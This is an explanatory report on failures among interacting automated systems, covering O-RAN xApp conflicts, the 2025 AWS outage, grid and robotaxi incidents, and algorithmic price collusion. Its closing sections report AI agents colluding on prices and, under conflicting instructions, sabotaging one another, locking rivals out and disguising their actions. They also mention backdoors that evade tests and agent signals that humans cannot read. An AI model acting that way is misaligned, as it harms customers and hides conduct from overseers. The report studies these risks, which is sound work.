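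In the experiments, applications with similar goals still lost 16% of throughput, the amount of data delivered per second. Applications with conflicting goals reduced performance by up to 30%.

A severity score measures how much two applications disagree, not how much users will suffer. Brach del Prever, Mohamadi and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Conflict Impact on Performance in O-RAN*, therefore used the same profiles to predict performance, taking an average weighted by how often each application acts. When two applications write to the same setting, the latest command stays in force until the next one, so the application that acts more often controls the setting for more of the time. If application i acts every τᵢ seconds, its weight is 1/τᵢ divided by the sum of 1/τ for all the applications. For two applications that act every 2 and 10 seconds, the weights are 5/6 and 1/6.

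The test used an emulated base station with three users. One xApp reduced the spectrum assigned to each slice to save energy, and the other increased it to raise throughput. The table gives the largest gap between the predicted and measured distributions, on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (the worst possible).

| Energy xApp acts every | Throughput xApp acts every | Spectrum assigned | Throughput | Data waiting in the queue |
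|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 1 s | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| 2 s | 10 s | 0.45 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| 10 s | 2 s | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0.28 |

The throughput predictions were fairly good, partly because the conflict had a limited effect on throughput. When each xApp ran alone, the gap between their spectrum assignments was 0.99 but the gap in throughput was only 0.34, so an operator who looked only at the assignments would have overestimated the harm.

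The worst prediction, 0.45, shows a limit of the method, which assumes that an application behaves the same way alongside others as it does alone. The energy xApp changed the assignment by only three blocks at a time and always left enough for users' requests. Each time the throughput xApp raised the assignment, the energy xApp had to lower it again in small steps, so it rarely reached the low values it had set when running alone. Brach del Prever and colleagues say that accuracy may fall further when the applications react strongly to each other. Instability is also most likely in those cases, as the batteries showed.

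### Counting conflicts

Recent experiments do not establish how often xApps conflict in practice. Sinha, Dzaferagic and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental Classification of xApp Conflicts in O-RAN*, connected five ordinary smartphones to a laboratory base station with three slices. One xApp moved capacity from quiet slices to busy ones. Another guaranteed 40% of the cell's capacity to one phone in each slice. In 17 minutes, their detector recorded 147 direct conflicts, 49 indirect ones and 11 that they labelled implicit.

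Most of these conflicts were inevitable. No slice could receive more than 39% of the capacity, so a 40% guarantee inside it could not be met. Three such guarantees also add up to 120% of the cell. Each time the second xApp issued its commands, it therefore created three direct conflicts and one indirect conflict. The detector ignored repeats within 20 seconds. The 11 "implicit" cases were repeated changes to a slice's capacity, which Sinha and colleagues say ordinary changes in traffic could also have caused.

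The experiment showed that real equipment will accept commands that contradict each other. The base station rejected only 11 of the 207 guarantees, and it did so because a phone had reconnected under a new identifier, not because the guarantee was impossible to meet. Sinha and colleagues did not measure whether users noticed. The effect may have been mild, since the base station often let a slice exceed its limit.

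Wadud and colleagues addressed the problem of scale by training neural networks to recognise each type of conflict. They generated artificial records for groups of 5 to 50 xApps, with a million time steps for each group size. Their best model labelled at least 99.96% of the cases correctly. In a separate simulation of 13 cells in central Dublin, the neural networks took about 0.12 milliseconds per case, compared with 0.41 milliseconds for a set of written rules.

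But the labels came from those same written rules, so the neural networks learned to imitate the rules and could not find conflicts the rules would miss. The Dublin data also contained only direct conflicts, the easiest kind to detect. The speed advantage matters little at this size, because 0.41 milliseconds is a small part of a 10-millisecond control cycle. It could matter more if an operator had hundreds of xApps and long logs to search.

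None of the xApp experiments described here ran on a commercial network. They show that separately built controllers can interfere with each other and that simple coordination often helps, but they cannot be used to estimate how often an operator should expect interference.

### Local goals and the goal for the whole

A group of agents can fail even when every member does its job. *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems* (Altmann, Schönberger and colleagues, 2024) traces such failures to how designers divide a task. The designer has a goal for the whole system, such as "deliver every parcel quickly", but no single agent can pursue it directly, because each one controls only its own actions and usually has only local information. The designer therefore gives each agent a local goal that approximates its part of the whole. Training or programming adds a further approximation, since an agent rarely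 meets even its local goal perfectly.

Altmann and colleagues express this as a test, F, that a system either passes or fails. They call a property emergent if the result for the group differs from the result of testing every member separately and requiring them all to pass:

F(π) ≠ F(π₁) ∧ … ∧ F(πₙ)

Here π is the group's behaviour, π₁ to πₙ are its members' behaviours, and ∧ means "and". The dangerous case is when every member passes but the group fails.

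They demonstrate it in gridworlds, simple simulations where agents move from square to square. In one, two agents start in neighbouring rooms joined by a doorway one square wide, and each has to reach a flag in the other room. An agent loses one point for every step and gains 50 for reaching its flag, so its local goal is to take the shortest route. Each agent receives its own position and that of its target, but no information about the other agent.

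Either agent can walk through the doorway and reach its flag when it is alone, but when both are present, they start at equal distances from the doorway, arrive at the same time and block each other. Neither steps back, because its shortest route still leads through the doorway. They stay there until the simulation stops after 30 steps, and neither reaches a flag. This happened both with agents that calculated a route and with agents that learned one.

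Altmann and colleagues fixed this by making the two routes different lengths. For the learned agents, they added an extra target that sent one agent on a short detour, and the agents reached both flags after an average of 13 steps. For the route-planning agents, they changed the penalty for crossing certain squares, and the average was 16.8 steps. Both fixes changed the local goals but not the global goal.

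This account fits the experiment by Cinemre and colleagues well. The goal for the whole network was a high data rate. Each xApp's local goal sounds the same, but it depended on the other resource being divided equally, as it was in training. This was no longer true once both xApps were running.

Badly written local goals explain the battery failure less well. Each battery had the right goal, a steady voltage, but nothing limited the group's combined gain. If we counted that missing limit as a flaw in the local goal, we could blame almost any failure on a badly written goal once we knew its cause. The explanation is more useful before installation, as a reason to check which assumptions about the other systems each local goal depends on.

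A gridworld also leaves out much of what makes real equipment difficult. Its agents move in whole steps and have no momentum, delay or faulty sensors. The deadlock depends on an exact tie, but two real warehouse robots would seldom reach a doorway at exactly the same moment, and they would probably have some rule for backing away. The example therefore shows that such a failure is possible, but not how often it would occur among hundreds of robots over a year. Altmann and colleagues acknowledge that their environments are simple and that designers may not know the global goal as precisely as the method assumes. They also knew about the deadlock before they designed the repair, an advantage the builder of a new plant would not have.

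### How Amazon's automation deleted a live plan

On the night of 19 October 2025, Amazon's cloud computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), had an outage in its Northern Virginia region that lasted more than 14 hours. It began when two copies of the same program acted on the same record. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes the sequence in detail.

DynamoDB is a database service that many other AWS services depend on. Computers find DynamoDB by looking up its name in the domain name system (DNS), which returns the network addresses of machines that can answer. Those addresses change often as Amazon adds machines or removes faulty ones, so AWS automated the updates. A program called the Planner regularly writes a new plan that lists the machines to use. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, apply the plans. They run independently in separate groups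 of data centres, so that updates can continue if one group fails.

The failure went as follows:

1. One Enactor picked up a plan and checked that it was newer than the plan in force. It was, and the Enactor began to apply it to a list of DynamoDB's network names.
2. This Enactor then ran into unusually long delays and had to retry several updates. Meanwhile, the Planner went on producing newer plans.
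3. A second Enactor picked up one of the newest plans and quickly applied it to every name on the list.
4. The second Enactor then started its clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied.
5. At about the same time, the delayed Enactor reached DynamoDB's main name for the region and overwrote the new plan with its old one. It had checked the plan's age only once, at the start, and that check was now out of date.
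6. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now the one in use. All the addresses for the main name disappeared.

The deletion also left the records in a state that prevented every Enactor from applying another plan, so the automation could not undo the deletion. From 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, no system could open a new connection to DynamoDB through the service's main name in the region. Engineers identified the DNS problem by 12:38 a.m. and restored the addresses by hand at 2:25 a.m.

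Programmers call this a race condition, an error that appears only when separate processes finish in a particular order. It resembles a direct conflict between xApps, in which two controllers write to the same setting and the last command takes effect. Each rule was sensible on its own, but each relied on an assumption that the delay made false. Checking a plan's age protects against old plans as long as the work is quick, and deleting very old plans is harmless if none of them is in use.

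### Leases and health checks

Restoring the addresses did not end the outage. AWS also rents out virtual servers, which run on physical machines. A management program keeps a "lease" on each machine and renews it every few minutes by checking the machine's state. Those checks depend on DynamoDB, so the leases gradually expired while the database was unreachable. Existing virtual servers kept running, but AWS could not start new ones on a machine without a lease.

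When DynamoDB came back, the management program tried to renew the leases across the whole region. There were so many that attempts timed out and went back into the queue, and soon the program was making no progress. The Iberian blackout involved the same kind of positive feedback, with each disconnection making others more likely. AWS had no established procedure for the lease problem. At 4:14 a.m., engineers began to restrict incoming work and restart parts of the program, which emptied the queues. All the leases were restored by 5:28 a.m.

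New virtual servers could now start, but another program had a backlog of network settings to send them, so some started without a working network connection. This caused problems for the load balancers, which spread incoming traffic across many servers. An automatic health-check system tests the servers and load-balancing machines and removes any that don't respond. It put new servers into service before their network settings had arrived, so the tests failed even though the machines were healthy. Machines that failed one test might pass a later one, so the system repeatedly removed and returned them.

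This switching overloaded the health-check system, and its tests began to run late. The delays triggered another automatic safeguard, which moved traffic away from entire groups of data centres, took healthy capacity out of service and caused connection errors. Engineers turned off this safeguard at 9:36 a.m., and the healthy machines came back into use. The engineers turned it on again at 2:09 p.m., and AWS says the disruption ended at 2:20 p.m.

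The outage is strong evidence that automated systems can conflict even when one company owns them all and they share an aim. Every part served to keep AWS's services available, yet two Enactors running the same code undid each other's work, which Hammond and colleagues would class as miscoordination. Amazon could inspect and test everything involved, and the flaw had still gone unnoticed, which complicates the idea that a single owner makes a group of systems safe. AWS's account describes conventional automation and mentions no learned component, so the outage is not evidence of how AI systems behave.

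Owning both the Planner and the Enactors did make the repair easier for Amazon, which switched them off worldwide until it could correct the race condition. It also announced limits on how much capacity a failed health check can remove. A mobile operator with a similar fault between two suppliers' xApps could switch one off, but would have to ask the suppliers to correct the code.

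## Why do many similar systems fail at the same moment?

The AWS outage began with two copies of one program. Other infrastructure contains thousands of copies of the same product. Healthy copies can all act at the same moment because they receive the same signal, such as a price, or they can all fail because they share a flaw, which engineers call a common-cause failure. A technician who inspects a failed machine afterwards may find a shared flaw, but if a shared signal caused the trouble, every machine will pass inspection.

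### Ten thousand water heaters

Suppose a town has 10,000 electric water heaters. Each draws 4 kilowatts (kW) when it is on, which is a tenth of the time. At any moment about 1,000 are on, so demand averages 4 megawatts (MW).

Suppose 10,000 heaters each draw 4 kW and are on 10% of the time, so their average demand is 4 MW. If they switch independently, demand stays very close to that average, with a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 30 heaters, or 0.12 MW. If they all switch on together, they draw 40 MW, even though no heater is faulty or uses more energy over the day than before.

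A common price can cause this directly, as on the feeder, if every heater's software waits for the cheapest hour.

A signal that only stops heaters from running can also cause a surge. An ordinary thermostat starts the heater when the water cools to a lower limit and stops it at an upper limit. Suppose this cycle takes five hours, with the heater on for half an hour. During an evening power shortage, the grid operator blocks all the heaters for an hour. In that hour, 2,000 heaters reach their lower limit but cannot start, and the 1,000 that were on when the block began still need to finish heating. When the block ends, these 3,000 heaters start together and draw 12 MW, three times the usual demand. Many of them will start together again about every five hours until differences in how households use hot water spread them out.

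Mehta and Meyn (2025), in *Functional role of synchronization*, treat such a heater as an oscillator, meaning something that repeats a cycle, and describe its position in the cycle as an angle, θ. The best-known model of how oscillators fall into step is the Kuramoto model. In it, the angle of oscillator i changes at the rate

ωᵢ + (κ/N) Σⱼ sin(θⱼ − θᵢ) + random noise

Here ωᵢ is the oscillator's natural speed, N is the number of oscillators and κ is the strength of the coupling between them. The sum speeds up an oscillator that is slightly behind the others and slows one that is slightly ahead. The oscillators stay scattered around the cycle until κ exceeds a critical value, and then they move in step. The critical value is higher when their natural speeds differ more, so a varied population is harder to synchronise. The model fits water heaters only loosely, because they respond to a common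 signal and not to each other.

Mean-field control is a way to use the heaters' flexibility without causing a surge. A single heater has little effect on a large population, so the designer replaces the other 9,999 with their average behaviour and works out the best rule for one heater responding to that average. The rule is consistent if 10,000 heaters following it would produce the same average. The grid operator then broadcasts a reference signal, and each heater combines it with its own water temperature.

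In a simplified example, an operator needs to turn on 500 more heaters to raise demand from 4 MW to 6 MW. Broadcasting "switch on" could start all 9,000 heaters that are off. If each of those heaters instead switches on with a probability of 1 in 18, about 500 will start, with a standard deviation of 22 heaters, or 0.09 MW.

No heater could work out the figure of 1 in 18 from its own tank. Mehta and Meyn stress that each appliance needs some information about the whole population, both to follow the operator's target and to avoid synchronisation. But if the operator broadcasts the wrong number, all 10,000 heaters receive it, so the broadcast meant to prevent synchronised switching could itself cause a common-cause failure.

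### Two controllers with the same flaw

Plants often install a second controller in case the main one fails. Suppose each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing when the plant needs it. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 1 in a million.

Now suppose that 5% of each controller's failures have a cause that disables both. The common cause contributes 0.05 × 0.001, which is 50 in a million. Two separate failures contribute (0.95 × 0.001)², which is 0.9 in a million. The total is about 51 in a million, so this small shared weakness makes the pair about 50 times as likely to fail as it would be if all failures were independent.

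| Controllers | Failures with a common cause | Chance that all fail, per million |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | none | 1 |
| 2 | 5% | 51 |
| 3 | 5% | 50 |
| 2 | 1% | 11 |

A third copy of the controller barely helps, because the common cause disables that one too.

Suppose a company has a fleet of 1,000 machines and each fails on one day in a thousand. If the failures are independent, about one machine fails each day, and the company could expect a day with ten or more failures about once in 25,000 years. If every failure comes from one shared flaw, all 1,000 machines fail together on one day in a thousand, and none fail on the other days. Testing a single machine would show the same failure rate in both cases, so the company can't use that test to find out whether its machines will fail together.

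### What AI systems share

Two suppliers can sell controllers that look different but run on the same underlying model. An input that causes an error in one will then probably cause an error in the other, since copies of a model often produce similar outputs. Separately built models can also share a gap in their training data. If neither model was trained on images taken through an icy camera lens, both may fail on the same winter morning.

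Shared cloud services are easier to overlook. A main controller and its backup may use unrelated models but run in the same cloud region, so an outage like Amazon's could stop both.

Updates can change the share of common failures overnight, because updating two controllers together can introduce the same flaw into both. This happened with conventional software in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate.

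Deliberate tampering is worse, because an attacker can choose when the systems fail. Thapa and colleagues point out that a model with a hidden backdoor may pass its tests if the test data never includes the trigger. They also find that tools for listing an AI system's components are immature, so an operator who buys from two suppliers may not know whether their products share a component.

There is little evidence on how often this leads to joint failures. Thapa and colleagues reviewed 157 sources on new capabilities for attack and defence, but only 23 on problems that spread between systems. The 5% in the example above is therefore an illustration and could be far too low for two controllers that run the same model.

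### Virginia, July 2024

At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a lightning protection device failed on a 230-kilovolt line in the eastern United States. PJM, the regional grid operator, places the event in the zone of Dominion, a Virginia utility. NERC's *Incident Review* describes what followed.

When a line has a fault, automatic equipment disconnects it and tries to reconnect it, because many faults clear by themselves. This fault was permanent, so each attempt caused another. The equipment tried three times at each end of the line, and the first attempts at both ends coincided, so the line had six faults in 82 seconds. Each lasted between 42 and 66 milliseconds and cut the local voltage to between 25% and 40% of normal.

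When the voltage dips, data centres switch to batteries or flywheels, and many return to grid power moments later. But at some sites, three dips within about a minute trigger a switch to backup power that lasts until somebody reconnects the site by hand. NERC (2025) called this a "3 strikes you're out" philosophy. In the incident NERC described, the third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 MW of demand left the grid at that moment. All of the roughly 1,500 MW lost in total was data centre demand, disconnected by the customers' own equipment.

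NERC attributes most of the loss to the interaction between the line's reconnection attempts and the counting rule. Both did what their owners intended. The switch to backup power worked inside each building, and according to an article in POWER Magazine, the resulting strain on the grid does not appear as a problem in a data centre's event log.

The consequences were mild. Frequency rose from 60 to 60.047 hertz, and voltage rose to 7% above its nominal level. Operators brought the voltage down by disconnecting capacitors. NERC describes fixed protection rules and mentions no AI controller, so the incident is evidence about conventional automation.

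A larger event followed in the same zone on 22 July 2026. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) describes it as the largest such transfer PJM had experienced, at about 3,800 MW. Dominion's preliminary timeline puts the first loss at 2,970 MW. The lost demand raised the voltage, and about a minute later another 1,099 MW left the grid in response. The two losses add up to slightly more than the total, and the figures may still change. This was the same positive feedback as in Spain, but in Virginia it stopped, and the customers returned to the grid within 30 minutes.

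### San Francisco, December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis, which use AI to drive, stopped at intersections around the city.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals on the day of the power cut, treating them as four-way stops. But a car can also send a request to a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and it waits for the answer. The power cut caused a surge of these requests, and the workers fell behind.

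Waymo (2026) reported in a later filing to California's regulator that its cars had few problems during the first hours of the power cut, which began to affect signals around noon. Requests rose well above normal at about 5 p.m., and the company suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In over 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

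Queues can explain why the trouble came on so quickly. Waymo has about 70 remote assistants, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Suppose all 70 are working and each answers one request a minute. With 60 requests a minute, there is almost no wait. With 80, a third more, the backlog grows by ten a minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting and a new request takes more than four minutes to reach the front.

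According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a centre for law and technology, some of the waiting robotaxis then blocked others, so somebody might have to free them in a particular order. That is difficult if the remote service handles each car separately.

The city's account is harsher than Waymo's. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents with driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called the company's hotline 31 times, and one spent 53 minutes on a call, mostly on hold. The agency thinks its numbers are too low because staff put emergency work ahead of record-keeping. SFCTA, the county's transport authority, reports that people had to retrieve Waymo cars by hand at least 63 times.

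AI was clearly involved in San Francisco, but it is less clear that the AI failed. The evidence points mainly to a cautious rule that Waymo introduced when its fleet was small and did not adapt as the fleet grew. Every car followed that rule, the power cut triggered it across the affected area, and the cars depended on the same group of people for help. Waymo has an interest in this explanation, and the city's records document the harm but do not establish its cause.

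Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in these requests. Its staff can also mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and means they send fewer requests. This should prevent the same backlog, but if staff marked the wrong area, every car there could rely less on human confirmation at the same time.

### Would different suppliers help?

An operator can reduce common-cause failures by buying different systems. In the example with two controllers, cutting the share of common failures from 5% to 1% lowers the risk of both failing from 51 to 11 in a million. Robotaxis from several companies, each with its own support centre, would also be less likely to lose help all at once.

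But two suppliers' products have to work together. Suppose the backup controller cannot always read the data that the main one leaves behind, and the handover fails 4% of the time. This adds 0.001 × 0.04, or 40 in a million, which cancels the whole gain. Separately built software can conflict even when it has the same goal, as happened with the xApps in open mobile networks. Staff also have to learn two systems and keep both up to date. In San Francisco, where SFMTA expects several more driverless-car companies, dispatchers would need a working hotline to each one.

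Different products can have the same weakness. The backup power systems in Virginia ranged from units of 3 to 4 kW in a single rack to units of 2 to 5 MW, and some used a flywheel and a diesel engine instead of batteries. The counting rule could run on both large and small battery systems, so buying a different design would not necessarily have avoided it. Driverless cars may have a similar problem. Fortune (2025) reports that they generally stop when they are unsure, so a second company's cars might have stopped at the same dark signals.

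When a shared signal causes the failures, varying the settings may help more than varying the suppliers, and it costs less. At most four of the six dips in Virginia fell within any one minute. A site set to disconnect after five dips in a minute would therefore have stayed on the grid, unless another protection disconnected it. If half the sites had used that setting, the loss at the third dip might have been about half as large. Randomised delays similarly vary the timing of each system's response.

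Grid operators have mostly chosen a different remedy, which is to require every large data centre to stay connected through short disturbances. The rules still vary. Egan and Choi (2026), in *PJM LCL Ride-through Requirements*, compare them:

- Dominion requires large customers to tolerate at least six reconnection attempts of 50 to 70 milliseconds each.
- AEP, another utility in PJM's region, requires them to tolerate at least two consecutive voltage disturbances. A data centre that disconnects at the third dip could meet this rule and still repeat the 2024 event.
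- PJM proposes a common rule that lets a data centre reduce its demand during a deep dip, but requires it to return to more than 90% of its earlier level within two seconds of the voltage recovering.
- ERCOT has a similar rule in Texas, but it exempts many sites that were operating or had approval by November 2025.

*NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reports that NERC and PJM both submitted proposals to the federal energy regulator in November 2026. In August, Wharton did not expect NERC's minimum requirements for staying connected to become part of a standard until 2027. PJM had already faced the problem when wind and solar equipment disconnected during minor disturbances, and it responded with voluntary guidelines in 2019.

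A uniform rule helps because the grid is safer if every data centre stays connected. But if every owner sets its equipment to meet the rule exactly, a disturbance slightly beyond the rule's limit could disconnect all the sites together. Spain had a similar problem, with many plants operating just below the voltage at which their protection would act. NERC's working group is proposing a minimum, so owners may build in more tolerance than it requires. Sites with different margins above the minimum would be less likely to disconnect together, but an owner who pays for extra margin receives little of the benefit.

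## What do agents that learn and plan add to the risk?

Most of the failures so far came from rules that people wrote in advance. Systems that learn or plan can also develop harmful strategies on their own. Electricity markets are a good place to see what learning adds, because economists have worked out in detail how competing sellers can keep prices high, and software already bids for many batteries.

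### Keeping a price high without an agreement

A seller can earn more in the short term by undercutting the others, so tacit collusion keeps prices high only if each seller expects to lose more than that in the price war that follows.

*The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, calculates when that threat is strong enough. Suppose two sellers offer the same product at the same cost, and would earn 100 euros a round between them at a high price. If both charge that price, each earns 50 euros a round. If one charges slightly less, it takes all the customers and earns about 100 euros in that round. The other seller then permanently cuts its price to cost, and neither makes a profit again.

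The better choice depends on how much a seller values future profit. Let δ be the value today of one euro earned in the next round. With n sellers and a total profit of π per round, keeping to the high price is worth

(π/n)(1 + δ + δ² + …) = π / (n(1 − δ))

to each seller, while undercutting is worth π. Keeping to the high price is therefore at least as good if

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

The threshold rises with the number of sellers, because each seller has a smaller share to protect and more to gain by taking everyone else's. It can also be written as an interest rate, since a higher rate makes a euro due next round worth less today.

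| Sellers | Lowest value of δ that sustains the high price | Highest interest rate per round |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 100% |
| 3 | 0.67 | 50% |
| 4 | 0.75 | 33% |
| 8 | 0.875 | 14% |

These are rates per round, and some electricity markets set a new price every five minutes. An interest rate of 10% a year is about one ten-thousandth of a percent per five minutes, so impatience would hardly ever prevent collusion in such a market. The more important conditions are that sellers notice undercutting, that punishing it is worth their while, and that newcomers can't enter and take the profit. The formula also assumes that one seller could supply the whole market, which a single power station usually can't.

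Even when all the conditions hold, the theory shows only that a high price could last. It does little to predict whether a particular industry will settle on one, as Ivaldi and colleagues point out. For bidding software, though, researchers can simulate the market and watch what the software learns.

### Four generators that learned to bid

In *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026) gave each of four simulated generators its own bidding agent, which learned by reinforcement learning with profit as the reward. Each generator could produce between 35 and 42 megawatts, at a true cost between 1 and 40 euros per megawatt-hour, and the market capped prices at 4,000 euros. After every round, each agent received its own output and profit and the price at each point on the network, but not the other agents' bids. The agents gave the next round's profit a weight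 of 0.99, above the 0.75 that the formula requires for four sellers.

The experiment covered 18 versions of the market, each with 100,000 rounds of training. They differed in the level of demand, how much the generators' costs varied and whether power lines had limited capacity. Prices rose furthest above the competitive level when the lines had limits. When the lines into a district are full, the local generator can charge more without help from its rivals, so these higher prices are not proof of collusion.

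To separate the two explanations, Seredyński and Tsaousoglou chose three suspicious versions and tested each in three ways:

- They forced one generator to bid for the most profit it could make immediately. In two versions, at least two of the other three generators lowered their bids, which reduced the first generator's profit, and later raised them again. In the third version, there was no such punishment.
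- They retrained the agents with very little memory and almost no weight on the future. The punishment disappeared from the two versions that had shown it.
- They let the generators take turns switching to whichever bid paid best at that moment. In the same two versions, switching paid at first but generally left the generators worse off later.

Seredyński and Tsaousoglou conclude that two of the markets are consistent with tacit collusion and that the third shows ordinary market power. They chose these markets because the markets looked suspicious, so the result can't be used to estimate how common collusion is.

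In the second test, agents with little memory stopped punishing, but they did not bid consistently lower than before. Much of the high price therefore probably came from the full power lines, and we can't tell from the experiment how much the learned punishment added. A regulator who banned bidding software from keeping a history might stop the punishment without lowering customers' bills much.

The training method may also have made coordination easier to learn. During training, the part of the software that evaluated the agents' choices could use information about the whole market, which competing companies would not normally share. After training, each agent bid using only its own history.

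### Evidence from a real market

Real markets are noisier than the simulation. Demand, costs and the network stayed the same for all 100,000 simulated rounds, so a fall in price could only come from somebody's bid. In a real market, the price may fall because the wind picked up, and a seller who can't tell why it fell may punish a rival who did nothing. Ivaldi and colleagues also find that changing demand and unequal costs make collusion harder, and that new entrants erode its profits. Regulators can examine bids and fine companies. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou describe their results as an alarm bell and call for more research.

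Evidence from Australia suggests that noise and regulation don't entirely remove the problem, although the cause there may be different. *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (Eschenbaum, 2026) studies large batteries whose owners use bidding software from outside suppliers. Two products, Tesla Autobidder and Fluence Mosaic, run two-thirds of the battery capacity for which the supplier is known.

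Eschenbaum looked for times when a battery had held back power that it could have sold at a profit. For each case, he recalculated the market price as if the battery had offered that power. Holding back made little sense for the battery's owner alone, but it did make sense if the software also counted the profits of other batteries using the same product, including those of rival companies. On a scale from 0 (the software gives rivals' profits no weight) to 1 (it gives them as much weight as the owner's), the estimate was close to 1.

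The effect appeared during the evening peak, and only when one supplier's software controlled more than about 30% of the battery capacity on offer near the market price. To check whether it was a coincidence, Eschenbaum replaced the real groups of batteries with 500 comparable groups that used different software. None explained the bids as well as the real ones. He estimates that the effect costs consumers about $5.5 million a year, which is modest for a national market, but the number of batteries is growing quickly.

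Because the batteries shared software, this is not evidence that independent agents learned to collude. The case is closer to controllers failing together because they share components. It is also hard to tell from the bids alone whether anyone designed the software to behave this way. But the result matters to competition authorities, who usually count owners and so would see these batteries as independent competitors.

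In July 2025, a reform made public how much energy the batteries in each region were storing, with mixed effects. Batteries responded better to shortages, which helps the grid, but bids from the same software also moved together more closely.

### Constructed scenarios for a smart grid

High prices cost customers money without necessarily endangering anyone. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, a study from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, consider how interacting agents might also threaten the electricity supply. They imagine a grid with AI agents at every level, from household refrigerators to the links between countries, and describe four patterns:

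- Herding: a favourable forecast leads several trading agents to buy electricity. The price rises, other agents buy because it is rising, and news of the increase attracts more buyers until the price collapses.
- Tacit collusion: rival companies' agents learn that matching each other's price increases pays off, so prices keep rising.
- Chaotic prices: some agents follow trends, others bet against them, and a third group sends misleading signals to profit from the followers. Prices swing between bubbles and crashes, with no pattern that anyone can plan around.
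- Unplanned communication: agents that train together develop their own signals because these help them coordinate. People can't read the signals, so they don't notice when the coordination becomes fragile or an attacker starts to manipulate it. In the worst case, the failure ends in a blackout.

Darius and colleagues based these scenarios on published research, not on observations of a real grid, and some steps have stronger support than others. For herding, the researchers cite evidence that traders followed one another during large swings in the price of oil, and for collusion, a simulation of companies that charge electric cars. Agents have also developed private signals in experiments. In one study of smart grids, agents that learned when to communicate sent 30–40% fewer messages while keeping the voltage stable. There is much less support for the idea that signals nobody can read could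 lead to a blackout, because that depends on several further failures in sequence.

The scenarios also borrow heavily from financial markets, where a trader can hold a share for years in the hope that its price will rise. Electricity has to be used or stored when it is delivered, so a price bubble has less time to grow. The surveys of utilities also showed that AI in today's control rooms mostly advises staff, so the grid in the scenarios is very different from the present one. The scenarios are therefore more useful as a list of things to test than as a forecast.

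### What copies of one model do

Language-model agents can read about a situation and act on it straight away, so they can affect each other without 100,000 rounds of training. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes a series of its own experiments in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026). In these experiments, groups of Claude agents shared computers, markets and projects.

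In one experiment, the agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They soon set up background programs that checked the queue 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million job requests and accepted 117. Asking more often makes sense for one agent, but when they all do it, none of them gains and the system spends its time rejecting requests. Repeated attempts also clogged the queues in the AWS outage, but engineers had written the program that made them, whereas the agents in the experiment came up with the tactic themselves.

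Copies of a model also tend to make the same choices. When 30 agents began working on a computer game at the same time, 18 of them gave their part of the project the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a writing exercise with no set subject, agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". Other agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the others but all do better if they cooperate. They settled on the same strategy and all betrayed one another at once, which lowered everyone's score.

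Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different histories and often different models. Still, agents' tendency to make the same choices could undermine the random delays that keep equipment from starting all at once. If a language-model agent replaced the random delay in each water heater and was told to "pick a time when others are unlikely to start", many of the agents might pick the same time. A random number generator would be cheaper and more reliable.

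Anthropic also tested pricing, with groups of three to eight agents that each aimed to maximise its own profit and sold goods that cost them all the same. When the agents had a private channel, they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without the channel, they used a public list to match each other's prices to the penny. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but matching prices are weaker evidence than an agreement, because perfect competition would also lead identical sellers to charge the same price. That price would be close to cost, and Anthropic does not report how high the matched prices were.

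Working as a group helped agents when the task was easy to divide. A group of 45 agents found 266 security flaws in software, compared with 21 for agents that worked separately. The group used about four times as much computation and searched more widely. When Anthropic counted only the code that both had searched, the two methods used a similar amount of computation per flaw. Only 12 flaws appeared in both sets, so each method found some that the other missed.

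Agents had more trouble when their work overlapped. Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a game together in 12 hours. Groups of 80 agents running two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code, but few made it into the game. Agents running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided clashes mainly by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents shared files and still completed most of their changes. Appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference. Keeping to separate files is a sensible solution for software, but the depot, the battery and the factory have to share the feeder.

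### Agents with incompatible instructions

In another experiment, Anthropic gave three copies of the same model conflicting tasks. Each had to rewrite a program on a shared machine in a different programming language, and none knew about the others at first. The agents had four hours, and Anthropic ran the test 120 times for each model.

Every model soon treated the others' obstruction as deliberate. The agents interfered with one another's work, tried to shut each other out of the machine and disguised what they were doing. Their only instruction was to finish a task, and the other agents were hindering that.

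Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended with one agent winning by force or never settled. But 98% of the 120 runs with Mythos 5, a newer and more capable model, ended in a truce. In many of the successful runs, the agents worked out that they had conflicting instructions, apologised, removed what they had done and asked for a person to decide.

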